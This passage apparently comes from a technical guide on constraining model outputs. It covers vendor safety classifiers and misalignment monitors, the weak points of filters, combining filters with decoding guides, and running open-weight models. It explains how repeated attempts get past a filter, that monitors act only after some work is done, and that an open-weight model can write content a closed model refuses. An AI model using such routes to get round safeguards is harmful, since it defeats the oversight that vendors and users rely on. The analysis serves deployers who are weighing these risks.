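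Whether blocking is enough depends on the constraint. A company that wants to prevent help with cyberattacks can accept an empty answer, because it satisfies the rule, but a company that needs a completed insurance form can't.

Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that can decline a request. The customer can then have Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 answer instead, though Anthropic doesn't retry requests that its system declines as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Switching models this way doesn't change how either model chooses tokens. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment while it works on a task, and can alert the customer or stop the conversation for review. This monitoring also runs separately from generation, so the model may have finished some of the work before the monitoring triggers an alert or a stop.

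Unlike a guide, a filter doesn't push the model towards the filter's blind spots, but users can still find them by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting one through. This is best-of-N with the user choosing among the drafts, so a vendor has to consider the number of attempts as well as the error rate per attempt.

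Filters and guides can also work together. The guide makes valid answers more common, so the filter blocks fewer answers, and the filter catches some of the guide's failures. Combining them helps most when they make different mistakes. In the toxicity tests by Welbl and colleagues, a filter combined with PPLM did better than either alone.

### Running an open-weight model

A deployer who needs control over every token can run an open-weight model instead. The deployer can then use any of the decoding methods, from backtracking samplers to expert pairs, and can also train the model. Training can matter more than access to the logits, since the trained CLICK model did far better on negative prompts than the decoding method DExperts.

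The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. For a task that last year's best models already did well, this gap may matter little, and a reliable mask or ban could be more useful than the extra ability. For harder tasks, the weaker model may be wrong more often, even when its answers are perfectly formatted.

Deployers can also have a closed model write the content and an open-weight model convert it into a format that the vendor's schemas don't support. The earlier experiments with drafts showed that a small model can do this, although conversion turned some correct drafts into wrong or invalid answers. This approach works when the closed model resists only the format. If it refuses to write the content, the open-weight model has to write it without the closed model's help.
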